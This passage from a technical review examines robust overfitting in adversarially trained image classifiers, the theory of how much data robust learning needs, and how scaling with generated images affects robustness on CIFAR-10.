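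These results also changed how researchers interpreted earlier progress. With the same architecture and 20-step attack as the TRADES paper, early-stopped standard adversarial training scored 57.7%, against the 56.6% reported for TRADES. Much of the apparent advantage of newer methods had come from comparing their best checkpoints with the overfitted final checkpoints of standard adversarial training. Rice and colleagues measured these results with PGD, but the decline also appears under AutoAttack. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) later reported that a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.74% to 41.84%.

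### Memorised labels

Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to the training labels, which normally put all the probability on one class. Some images lie close to the boundary between classes, and such confident labels no longer suit them after an attack. The network learns the easy images first, then memorises the hard ones along with their unsuitable labels, which makes it less robust on new images.

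Networks certainly can memorise training data under adversarial training. When Dong, Xu and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 training picture a random label, TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training set. As further support, they observed that overfitting disappeared when the attack budget was small, and that two networks trained from different random starting points agreed closely on which pictures were hard. The rank correlation between the two networks' losses was 0.85, where 1 would mean an identical order.

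Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, made the idea more precise. Suppose an attack turns clear pictures of cats into pictures that are cats with a probability of only 90%. Adversarial training still uses the label "cat" for all of them, which is equivalent to mislabelling 10% of them. Under some smoothness assumptions, they proved a lower bound on this label noise that rises with the attack budget and with the ambiguity of the original pictures.

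In their most informative experiment, Dong, Liu and Shang did not use adversarial training. They attacked 5,000 training pictures once, using a network that was already robust, and then trained a new network on the fixed results in the ordinary way. With an attack budget of 16/255, test error fell and then rose. It did not rise with the original pictures, or with random noise at a much larger budget of 80/255. Something specific to adversarial changes therefore makes the data harder to learn from. They also found that a fairly large network's robust test error began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs, as happens in ordinary training on noisy labels.

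Noisy labels can damage robustness. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) reports that in tests based on MNIST, memorising wrong labels sharply raised error under attack, while ordinary test error grew much more slowly. But overfitting can also occur when every label is correct. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) describes a linear classifier trained on correct labels, with training attacks that never change the true class. Fitting the training set as closely as possible still made the classifier less robust on new data, and stopping training early helped.

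### Sharp minima

Another explanation is that training can settle in a narrow valley of the loss, where a small change in the weights raises the loss sharply. The loss depends on the weights in a similar but not identical way for training and test pictures, and in a narrow valley this small mismatch can make the test loss much higher than the training loss. In a broad, flat valley, the same mismatch raises the loss only slightly.

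Wu and colleagues moved their network's weights in random directions and recomputed the attacks at each new position. The loss landscape was flat until the best epoch, then became sharper as the gap between training and test robustness widened. Two earlier groups had looked for a link between sharpness and this gap but had not found one. Wu and colleagues attributed that to the earlier groups' reuse of adversarial examples made for the original weights, which are weaker against the shifted network.

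Stutz and colleagues measured sharpness across many training methods by randomly shifting each layer's weights by up to half their norm and recording how much the loss under attack rose. This rise had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss on attacked test images. Sharpness in the worst direction, measured with far smaller shifts, had a correlation of 0.54.

The correlation is strong enough to make sharpness a useful warning sign, but sharpness could be a by-product of memorisation. Flatness alone also didn't guarantee a large gain in robustness. Label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes, roughly halved the baseline's average sharpness but raised robust accuracy by only 1.6 points.

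### An attack that changes with the network

Adversarial training recomputes the attack as the network's weights change, and the attack succeeds less often once the network fits its training pictures well. Wu's training attack succeeded on about 40% of the training pictures at epoch 103, but on only 16% by epoch 200. By then, most of the altered pictures used for training no longer fooled the network.

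The attack adapts to the model as it trains, which also makes training less stable. Dong, Xu and colleagues proved that a small change in the weights can change the gradient of the adversarial loss more than that of the ordinary loss, with an extra term that grows with the attack budget. *PRBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark, highlights a related theorem by Xiao and co-workers in which the adversarial loss's lack of smoothness adds a term to the bound on generalisation error.

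Dong, Liu and Shang's results with frozen pictures show that overfitting can happen even when the attack doesn't change during training. A large gap between training and test robustness can also appear when training uses no attack at all. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* describes networks designed to limit how much the output can change when the input changes, so robustness can be proved for each picture. After 3,000 epochs, one such network had almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, even for changes of Euclidean length 1, but did much worse on the test set.

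### Telling the explanations apart

Many of the usual observations fit every explanation. For example, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows much milder overfitting at a perturbation budget of 2/255 than at larger ones. A larger budget distorts labels more, but it also makes the training gradient less stable and the training set harder to fit. A remedy's success also fits every explanation, because anything that keeps a network from fitting its training images closely will limit memorisation, keep the loss landscape flatter and leave more adversarial examples for the attack to find.

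One result complicates a simple version of the label account. When Stutz and colleagues added random label noise during training, final robust test accuracy rose by 6.6 points. Label smoothing, which gives the network the same targets on average, helped far less. The harm may therefore come from memorising particular wrong labels, which randomness makes harder, rather than from inaccurate targets in general.

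Two experiments could better separate the effects of label noise and sharpness. The first would keep the training procedure the same and replace only the labels of attacked pictures, using people's judgements of how ambiguous each picture has become. Existing methods take softer labels from a network, which also limits that network's confidence in general. The second would compare networks that fit the attacked training pictures equally well but differ in flatness. On present evidence, label noise is one of several causes, and the case for sharpness as an independent cause is weaker.

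### Remedies that improve on early stopping

Adversarial weight perturbation, the method of Wu and colleagues, flattens the landscape directly by attacking the weights as well as the pictures:

min over w of max over v of ρ(w + v), with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖wₗ‖ for every layer l

Here w stands for the weights, v for the change to them, and ρ for the average loss on attacked pictures. The limit is relative to the length of each layer's weights because layers differ in scale. With γ = 0.005, a layer whose weights have length 20 may move by at most 0.1. Each training step then goes as follows:

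1. Attack a batch of pictures with ten steps of PGD.
2. Hold those pictures fixed and move the weights one step in the direction that most raises the average loss of the batch, within the limit.
3. Compute the gradient for the weight update at this worse position.
4. Return to the original weights and apply the update there.

The extra computation adds about 8% to training time. On CIFAR-10, it raised a ResNet-18's best robust accuracy under PGD from 52.79% to 55.39%, and its robust accuracy after 200 epochs from 44.44% to 54.73%. Under AutoAttack, a larger network gained 1.4 points with standard adversarial training (52.60% to 54.04%) and 3.1 with TRADES (53.08% to 56.17%). A network whose training data already included 500,000 extra images gained only half a point.

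It isn't clear that flatness produced these gains. In tests by Stutz and colleagues, the method reached 57% robust accuracy on the training set, compared with 89% for the baseline, so it also kept the model from fitting the training data closely. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) likewise attributes the improvement mainly to less overfitting, and reports that large weight perturbations reduce even the best robust accuracy.

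Weight averaging is simpler. Alongside the network in training, the trainer keeps a second set of weights and after each update moves it slightly towards the current ones:

average ← 0.999 × average + 0.001 × current weights

The final network uses the averaged weights. An old set of weights keeps about 37% of its original influence after 1,000 updates, or roughly ten epochs with batches of 512 CIFAR-10 images. The good early weights therefore fade from the average, which eventually overfits as well. In Stutz and colleagues' tests, averaging added 1.6 points with early stopping and 2.8 without it, but a gap of 50 points remained at the end.

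In *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) combined CutMix, which replaces part of each picture with part of another, with averaging. Averaging combines many versions of the network from training, so it should help most when the later versions are as good as the earlier ones. CutMix alone prevented the decline in robust accuracy but didn't raise its peak, which agrees with Rice and colleagues' finding that such augmentation adds little by itself. With averaging, CutMix gave about three points more robust accuracy than the usual random cropping with averaging. Their best CIFAR-10 model trained without outside data reached 60.07% robust accuracy, up from a previous record of about 57%, under a demanding mixture of AutoAttack's PGD attacks and a further targeted attack.

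Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined weight averaging with softer labels, which they took from the outputs of networks trained beforehand. Across several datasets and training methods this raised robust accuracy by 0.22 to 2.03 points and clean accuracy by 3.72 to 6.68. Dong, Xu and colleagues tried a different source of soft labels. Their method, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's own predictions for each picture and penalises departures from it. They compared several methods under AutoAttack on a ResNet-18:

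| Method (CIFAR-10) | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| Label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% |
| Learned smoothing, Chen and colleagues | 50.42% | 49.83% |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% |

The learned methods almost eliminate the late decline, but they raise the best checkpoint by less than three points. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) simplifies the approach by taking soft labels from a weight-averaged copy of the network being trained, so it needs no network trained beforehand.

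Early stopping is now routine, and weight averaging is a common addition. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls them partial remedies and lists overfitting among the main obstacles to using adversarial training in practice.

New methods continue to target the gap. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, start from methods that also train on pictures altered to make the network *more* confident. They found that this extra confidence often comes from the background rather than the object. Their method estimates whether each picture's background helps or misleads the network, and corrects the network's targets accordingly. They report better robustness than baselines with matching architectures and schedules, and a significantly smaller gap. Robust test accuracy under AutoAttack is a better measure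 of progress than the gap, because a method can shrink the gap just by fitting the training set less well.

### When a close fit does no harm

Overfitting is called benign when a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved that this can happen under attack in a simplified vision transformer. A vision transformer is a network that divides a picture into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to weigh them against one another.

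Each artificial picture in their analysis has one patch with a signal, μ₊ or μ₋ depending on the class, and several patches of random noise. The two signals have equal length ‖μ‖ and are at right angles to each other and to the noise. The network has one attention layer followed by a fixed linear layer. An attacker may move every patch by a distance of up to τ, and the outcome depends on how τ compares with the signal:

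- **Small τ**, below roughly ‖μ‖ divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width. Training proceeds much as it would without an attacker, and the network learns to attend to the signal.
- **Moderate τ**, up to about the size of ‖μ‖. The attack cancels what the attention layer would have learned, so the network weighs all patches almost equally and acts as a linear model. It can still generalise, but it needs more data or a stronger signal.
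- **Large τ.** Generalisation error becomes significant, and the overfitting is no longer benign.

For small and moderate τ, the robust training loss approaches zero and, with high probability,

robust test error ≤ exp(−C · d · SNR² · (1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

where C is a constant, d is the number of values in a patch, and SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Setting τ to zero gives the bound on clean error. If that bound is 0.03%, an attacker who can move each patch by half the signal's length raises it to about 13.5%, because the exponent shrinks to a quarter of its size.

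The theorem leaves out much of what seems to cause overfitting in practice. It assumes that every label is correct, that the signal never varies within a class, and that training uses the true worst-case attack on the whole dataset at every step, whereas real training uses PGD on small batches. It also requires d to grow at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the fourth power is about 6 × 10¹⁸, while a whole image has 3,072 numbers. Zhang, Ding and colleagues report that experiments on artificial data, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet agree with their predictions, but the proof doesn't cover networks of realistic size.

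Other assumptions lead to the opposite result. The theory behind the noiseless linear classifier that overfitted assumes that the number of dimensions grows only in proportion to the number of examples. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) studies an idealised model of very wide networks, in which error under attack climbs steeply as training continues. Averaging predictions over randomly perturbed copies of the input, after discarding extreme values, kept the error stable on one-dimensional data but worked poorly on high-dimensional and real data.

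## Does learning a robust classifier need more data in principle?

A wide gap between robustness on training and test images might mean that the training set was too small, or that adversarial training uses it poorly. Theorists study this by asking how many examples any learning method would need. Work from 2018 suggested that robustness requires extra data. A proof from September 2026 shows that it requires essentially none if worst cases are compared, and both results are correct.

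### A problem where one example is enough

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed an artificial problem with two classes. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is a list of d numbers:

x = y·θ + σ·noise

Here θ is a fixed vector of Euclidean length √d that the learner doesn't know, and the noise in each entry is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Since σ can be as high as a constant times the fourth root of d, the noise in any single entry can be much larger than the signal when d is large.

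One labelled example is still enough to learn an accurate classifier. The learner uses yx as its weight vector, w, and labels a new input by the sign of w·x. Suppose d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. For a new input with label +1, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600. The average is nearly four standard deviations above zero, so errors are very rare.

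If an attacker can change each entry by up to ε = 0.25, the attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, as with any linear classifier. The weights are mostly noise and their average absolute value is about 4.1, so the attack lowers the score by about 10,200, slightly more than the average score. The classifier then mislabels roughly half of all inputs.

More examples help because averaging reduces the noise in the weights but keeps θ. With ten examples, the average size of a weight falls to about 1.5, and the attack lowers the score by only about 3,800. Before the attack, the score still averages 10,000, with a standard deviation below 1,000, so the classifier is robust.

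This calculation covers one learning method, but Schmidt and colleagues also proved a minimum number of examples for any method. With σ near the top of its range, a method that sees fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples has an expected robust error of almost one half, which is no better than giving every input the same label. Averaging succeeds with about ε²√d examples for budgets up to 0.25, though one example is still enough when the budget is below about a quarter of d^(−1/4). Apart from the logarithm, the number of examples needed therefore grows with the square root of the dimension, so an input with 100 times as many entries needs about ten times as many examples.

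The proof starts from the learner's best guess of θ after a few examples. The noise leaves so much doubt that every entry of this guess, z, is close to zero. As far as the learner can tell, new positive inputs are spread around z and new negative inputs around −z. If no entry of z exceeds ε in size, the attacker can subtract z from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes are then spread around zero in exactly the same way, so no classifier can tell them apart. The attacker can do this without knowing which classifier the learner chose.

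In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, robustness lowered accuracy however much data the learner had. Here a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, and the learner only lacks the data to find it. Bhagoji and co-workers later extended the gap from ℓ∞ attacks to other ℓp norms, according to Wu, Huang and Zhang's *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022).

### When a threshold removes the difference

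In Schmidt and colleagues' other model, every entry of x is either +1 or −1 and matches the corresponding entry of y·θ slightly more often than not, perhaps 60% of the time when d = 10,000. One example is again enough to learn an accurate classifier, and the number of examples needed to learn a robust linear classifier again grows roughly with √d.

A slightly different classifier doesn't need the extra data. It first rounds every entry to the nearer of +1 and −1, then applies the weights learned from one example. An attacker with ε = 0.9 can turn a 1 into 0.1, but rounding turns it back into 1. Rounding undoes every attack with ε below 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. Two problems can therefore be equally easy for ordinary learning but need very different amounts of data for robust learning.

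MNIST digits are nearly black and white, so thresholding should help there too, and a fixed thresholding layer sharply reduced the number of training pictures that a robust network needed. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, where pixel values vary continuously. Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on growing portions of SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training pictures, and found that clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. This fits their theory, but the result comes from particular networks, and a better learning method might have needed less data.

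### Guarantees for every distribution

In learning theory, a guarantee usually has to hold for every data distribution. The learner starts with a class of classifiers, such as all networks with a certain architecture, and tries to do nearly as well as the best one in it. The amount of data this takes depends on the class's Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, the classifiers that cut a line at some point and label everything to the right positive have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single point either label, but they can't label the left of two points positive and the right one negative. For classifiers that divide a plane with a straight line, the VC dimension is 3.

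In ordinary learning, the learner can simply choose the classifier with the fewest training errors. If the VC dimension is finite this works, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to it. The robust counterpart is robust empirical risk minimisation, or RERM:

choose h from the class to minimise Σᵢ max over allowed x′ᵢ of 1[h(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the training examples on which an attacker can succeed. Adversarial training approximates RERM in practice by replacing the exact maximum with PGD and the error count with a smooth loss.

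Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that RERM can fail even for a class of VC dimension 1. To illustrate their construction, suppose there are 300 pictures, all labelled +1. Each classifier in the class misclassifies one point near each of 100 of the pictures, within the attacker's reach, and is right everywhere else. No two classifiers misclassify the same point. The data come from 200 of the pictures, and one classifier makes no errors near any of them.

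A learner that sees 100 of these 200 pictures can rule out every classifier with a flaw near them. Many classifiers remain, each with 100 flaws near the 200 pictures the learner hasn't seen, and it can't tell which of those pictures belong to the data. On average about half of the flaws will be near pictures that do, so an attacker succeeds on roughly a quarter of the data. A larger training set would solve this particular problem, but Montasser and colleagues combined such classes, one for each training-set size, into a single class that still has VC dimension 1 and for which no amount of data is enough. The failure affects every proper learner, meaning one that has to choose its classifier from the class.

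An improper learner may combine classifiers into one outside the class, which solves the problem in this example. At most one classifier is wrong at any hidden point, so a majority vote of three different classifiers is right at every hidden point.

Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper learner exists for every class of finite VC dimension and every set of allowed changes. But their method was complicated, and their bound on the data needed grew with v·v\*, where v is the VC dimension and v\* is the dual VC dimension, which swaps the roles of points and classifiers. For linear classifiers v\* is about as large as v, but for some classes it reaches 2^(v+1) − 1. With v = 10, that is 2,047 and the product is 20,470, compared with 10 for ordinary learning. Nobody knew whether robust learning needed so much more data or the bound was loose.

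### A majority vote over random halves

The bound was loose. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that in the worst case robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. With n training examples and probability at least 1 − β, their learner achieves

robust error ≤ R\* + C·(√(R\*·k/n) + k/n), where k = v + log(1/β)

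Here R\* is the robust error of the best classifier in the class and C is a fixed constant. If R\* is zero, getting within α of it takes on the order of k/α examples. In general it takes on the order of k/α², so halving the tolerated excess error quadruples the data. Ordinary learning has the same requirements. No robust learner could improve on them for every set of allowed changes, because if the attacker can't change anything, the robust problem is the ordinary one. The bound doesn't contain the size or shape of the set of allowed changes.

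The method is called binomial bagging. In the error-free case it works as follows:

1. Toss a coin for every training example and keep the example if it lands heads. This leaves about half of the data.
2. Run RERM on the examples that remain.
3. Do this for every possible subset, and label a new input by majority vote.

To bound the error, Hanneke and Shaeiri remove one training example, form the vote from the others, and check whether an attacker can fool it on the example they removed. They repeat this for every example. Let q be the number of examples on which the attacker succeeds, and for each of these fix one altered version that fools the vote. A counting argument shows that q is at most 60v:

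1. Half of all subsets omit a given one of these q examples. At least half of the classifiers trained on those subsets get its altered version wrong, since otherwise the vote would be right. So at least a quarter of all classifiers get it wrong.
2. The average classifier therefore gets at least q/4 of the altered versions wrong. Some classifiers may make fewer errors, but at least one in 16 must make q/5 or more.
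3. RERM resists every allowed attack on the examples it trained on, so a classifier can get an altered version wrong only if its subset omitted the original. All classifiers that share a particular pattern of q/5 or more errors must have omitted the same q/5 or more examples. Coin tosses do that with probability at most 2^(−q/5).
4. A class of VC dimension v can produce at most (eq/v)^v different error patterns on q points, where e is about 2.718. These patterns have to account for at least a sixteenth of the classifiers:

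1/16 ≤ (eq/v)^v · 2^(−q/5)

The exponential shrinks faster than the number of patterns grows, so the inequality fails once q is large. For v = 1 and q = 60, the right-hand side is about 0.04, which is less than 1/16.

A new test example is like a removed training example, since neither was used to build the vote. The average robust error is therefore at most about 60v/n. With v = 10 and 60,000 training examples, this bound is 1%. To get a guarantee that holds with high probability, not just on average, Hanneke and Shaeiri combine the votes from training sets of several lengths. When every classifier in the class makes some robust errors, a cut-off of one half is too crude, so they use the share of votes as a score and choose the cut-off on held-out data.

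*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) had proved the error-free case slightly earlier. Hanneke and Shaeiri credit this work and describe their own as independent. Montasser's method draws random samples with replacement, runs RERM on each and takes a majority vote. The proof works for the same reason as the three-way vote. Each classifier may have flaws near most pictures, but for most pictures no single altered version fools many of the classifiers at once. For the general case, Montasser's bound has logarithmic factors that Hanneke and Shaeiri's does not.

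### Why both results hold

Schmidt and colleagues study one distribution, whereas the 2026 theorem compares worst cases over all distributions. A linear classifier with d = 10,000 weights belongs to a class of VC dimension 10,000, so the worst-case guarantee requires a number of examples proportional to 10,000, with or without an attacker. On the much easier Gaussian problem, one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, and a robust one takes on the order of √d, or 100. Robustness can therefore multiply the number of examples needed on an easy distribution and still leave it well below the number needed on the hardest one.

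The new theorem doesn't refute the idea that CIFAR-10 is too small for robust learning, because image classification involves one distribution, which is probably not the hardest. It does rule out a general law that robustness must require more data. It also suggests that the learning rule may be part of the problem, since a vote can succeed with data on which RERM alone fails.

The theorem doesn't provide a practical algorithm for deep networks. The exact vote runs over 2ⁿ subsets, a number with about 15,000 digits for 50,000 pictures. A random selection of subsets is enough, but it has to include on the order of v\* of them, and each requires a separate run of RERM. Montasser proved that for some classes, a learner that runs RERM fewer than v\* times can fail however many examples it has. For ordinary learning, three runs and a majority vote are enough. The RERM runs can at least be done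 in parallel.

Neural networks pose two further obstacles. RERM has to find a classifier with the fewest possible robust training errors, and adversarial training doesn't guarantee that. A large network's VC dimension is also typically in the millions, so with 50,000 images the bound of 60v/n is far above 100% and guarantees nothing. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote of adversarially trained networks, each trained on a random half of the data, would generalise better or overfit less. This would be straightforward to test on CIFAR-10, but an informative test would have to compare the vote with one large network trained with the same total compute. Hanneke and Shaeiri also point out that far fewer examples may be enough for a particular class and a particular kind of attack, and the exact number remains unknown.

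### The law of robustness

A related line of theory concerns the size of the model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, L, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that caused it. If L = 2, moving an input by a distance of 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.2. They proved that any model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise level must have

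L ≥ about √(nd/p)

leaving out logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise. A model with as many parameters as examples can fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant is at least of order √d, or about 55 for CIFAR-10 images. Bringing L down to a constant takes about nd parameters, d times as many.

In high dimensions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all random inputs, so it is unlikely to match labels that vary at random. The chance that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters behaves like a collection of roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging this gives the law. The argument assumes that the inputs concentrate as Gaussian data do (the "isoperimetry" of the title), that the weights are of moderate size, and that the labels contain some noise.

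Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, in which robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. If MNIST images vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet it requires 10 to 100 billion, whereas robust networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. Bubeck and Sellke called these estimates highly speculative, and the MNIST results support the law only weakly because the range of assumed dimensions is so wide.

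The law applies only to models whose error on the training data is below the noise level. It does not apply to training that stops at the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke saw the success of early stopping in experiments by Rice and colleagues as confirmation. Size alone also does not guarantee robustness. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, cites work by Bombari and co-workers on a type of model that stays non-robust however many parameters it has. Peter extends the law to data with heavier tails than Gaussian data, as long as there are enough examples for the model's complexity. This line of work started with a conjecture about two-layer networks with weights of any size, which Peter reports that Shmalo proved in July 2026, up to one logarithmic factor.

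None of this directly concerns robust accuracy on new data. The law relates training error to smoothness, and Bubeck and Sellke called its connection to robust generalisation a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, took it up. They begin with a simple inequality for squared error, in which σ² is the noise level and ρ is the distance an attacker may move an input:

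robust test error − robust training error ≥ σ² − (√(training error) + Lρ)²

With a noise level of 0.04, a training error of 0.01 and Lρ = 0.05, the gap between training and test robustness is at least 0.0175. Making the function smoother raises this minimum, because smoothness lowers the robust training error while the test error can't fall below the noise level. A model that fits noise therefore has this gap even if it is very smooth.

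More and colleagues then ask how large L must be for such a gap to be possible. Among all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, L must be of order n^(1/d), a result Wu, Huang and Zhang had already obtained for arbitrary bounded data without an attacker. This requirement is very weak in high dimensions. For 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is about 1.004. Among functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on the attacker's reach and on a term that shrinks as the training set grows. They haven't tested the result in experiments, and it covers squared error, whereas most robust classifiers are trained with a different loss. Their bound also doesn't include the number of parameters, so it can't show whether a larger network would have a smaller gap.

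## Can more data, larger models and more computing close the gap?

The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, and theoretical results don't establish whether that is enough for robust learning. Since 2019, researchers have studied the question empirically by training on more images.

### Extra images, found and generated

In 2019, Yair Carmon and co-workers added photographs that nobody had labelled, with an undefended classifier guessing the labels, as in the robust self-training of Raghunathan and colleagues. The extra pictures get their own term in the objective:

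total loss = Σ R(x, y) over the labelled pictures + w · Σ R(x̃, ŷ) over the extra pictures

Here R is the loss that adversarial training uses for one picture, ŷ is the guessed label, and w is the weight given to the extra pictures. If R is the TRADES loss, a wrong guess does limited harm, because only the first of the loss's two terms uses the label.

In 2021, Gowal and co-workers switched to pictures generated by a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. The objective keeps the same form, and if the generator can draw a requested class, that class serves as the label. In 2023, Wang, Pang and co-workers used a newer diffusion model with more realistic output and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. Two years earlier, the best model of Rebuffi and colleagues, which also used no outside data, had reached 60.07%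 under a similar attack. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, call the 2023 recipe arguably the most effective remedy for robust overfitting so far.

The generator in that recipe was trained only on CIFAR-10's training pictures, so its output can't add information about cats or ships that the originals lack. The generated pictures probably help by making memorisation harder. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, use four generated pictures for every real one, drawn from a pool of 50 million. Over 2,000 epochs of 50,000 pictures each, the network trains on each real picture about 400 times, instead of the 2,000 times it would without generated pictures. It trains on a typical generated picture only once or twice.

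They also varied the mixture of real and generated pictures. A vision transformer trained on real pictures alone withstood a 40-step PGD attack on 56.9% of test pictures. That rose to 71.3% with an equal mixture, 73.8% when nine in ten training pictures were generated, and 73.6% when all of them were. Once there are enough good generated pictures, the real ones hardly matter. This suggests that the shortage was partly due to how training used the 50,000 pictures, not only to their number.

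Huang and colleagues also make use of the diffusion model's internal features. They add a term that rewards the classifier when its features for an attacked picture, after passing through a small conversion network, point in the same direction as the diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy copy of the original:

loss = adversarial loss − λ · cosine similarity of the two sets of features

This improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet beyond the gains from the generated images. Once trained, the classifier no longer needs the diffusion model, so it runs at its normal speed.

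### A formula for the gains

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested how far this approach could go. They did 238 training runs with eight WideResNets, the usual type of network for this task, which had 6 million to 316 million parameters. The training pictures came from seven generator settings of different quality, with 5 to 100 million pictures from each of four settings and 5 to 30 million from each of the other three. Each network saw almost every picture only once.

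They measured picture quality with FID, a score that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. Zero means that the statistics match. The seven settings ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. With the fitted constants filled in, their main formula for the test loss is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. A larger network shrinks the first term and more pictures shrink the second. Neither affects the third, which only better pictures can lower. A further fit turns the loss into accuracy under a 40-step attack, which tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack:

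accuracy ≈ 1.26 − 0.75 · L

For the largest network and 100 million pictures of the best quality, the three terms are 0.06, 0.11 and 0.56, which gives an accuracy of about 71%. Most of the loss comes from the third term, which scaling can't reduce. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the pictures would take a hundred times as much computing and raise accuracy by about five percentage points.

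The formula predicted the loss well for two generator settings that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit. It also implied that the most efficient way to use a larger computing budget is to increase network size and data at about the same rate. By that standard, the 2023 record holder was too large for its training data. With the same computing budget, a network less than a third of its size reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack. A larger run, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images (300 million of them distinct), reached 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. Another network, trained only on generated images, still reached 71.7%.

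Adversarial training takes a lot of computing because every training image needs its own attack. Bartoldson and colleagues count an adversarial training step with ten PGD steps as equivalent to 27 forward passes, compared with three for an ordinary training step.

### How far the prediction reaches

If N and D grow without limit, only the last term of the formula remains. Accuracy would then level off at about 84% with the best existing generator and at about 90% with a perfect one (FID = 0), the plateau Bartoldson and colleagues predict. They estimate that, even with unlimited perfect data, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

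These figures are far outside the data. The formula is based on runs that span a roughly thousandfold range in computing, and 10³⁰ operations is about four billion times the largest run. No generator has an FID of zero. All the networks were WideResNets, and the figures also depend on the conversion from loss to accuracy holding at losses that nobody has observed. Scaling laws describe past results and may fail at larger scales. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes this point about language models, where the pattern has held over six orders of magnitude in model size.

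The result also depends on the choice of formula. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second one that handles poor-quality images better, and its lowest possible loss is 0.52 instead of 0.48. With the same conversion, accuracy levels off at about 87%, so no amount of computing would reach 90%. The estimate of 10³⁰ is therefore best read as a sign that scaling this recipe would take an impractical amount of computing, not as a precise requirement. The prediction of slow gains over the next tenfold or hundredfold increase in computing is much safer, because it extrapolates less far from the actual training runs.

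### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

A plateau below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula, or from test images that nobody could classify correctly. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their research team and GPT-4 to classify the attacked versions of the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. The three people got about 64% right on average, and each did at least 21% worse on the attacked images than on the originals.

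If people also correctly classified the 7,371 pictures on which the attack failed, their accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%. This figure estimates the share of pictures that still match their labels after an attack on this particular network. It doesn't measure how robust human vision is, because the attacks targeted the network rather than people. The attack doesn't account for all of the 9.5% error, since the three people also misclassified more than a tenth of the 2,629 other pictures in their original form.

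Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked picture valid if at least two of the four participants classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid pictures. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. For example, one picture of a horse now looked like a dog. In the other 61%, people could no longer make out a clear object.

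This weakens an argument about the accuracy trade-off. Yang and colleagues measured wide gaps between classes, but only among existing pictures. An attacker can make a blurry horse look like a dog without matching any existing picture of a dog. In an image 32 pixels square, changing each pixel by up to 8 levels can be enough.

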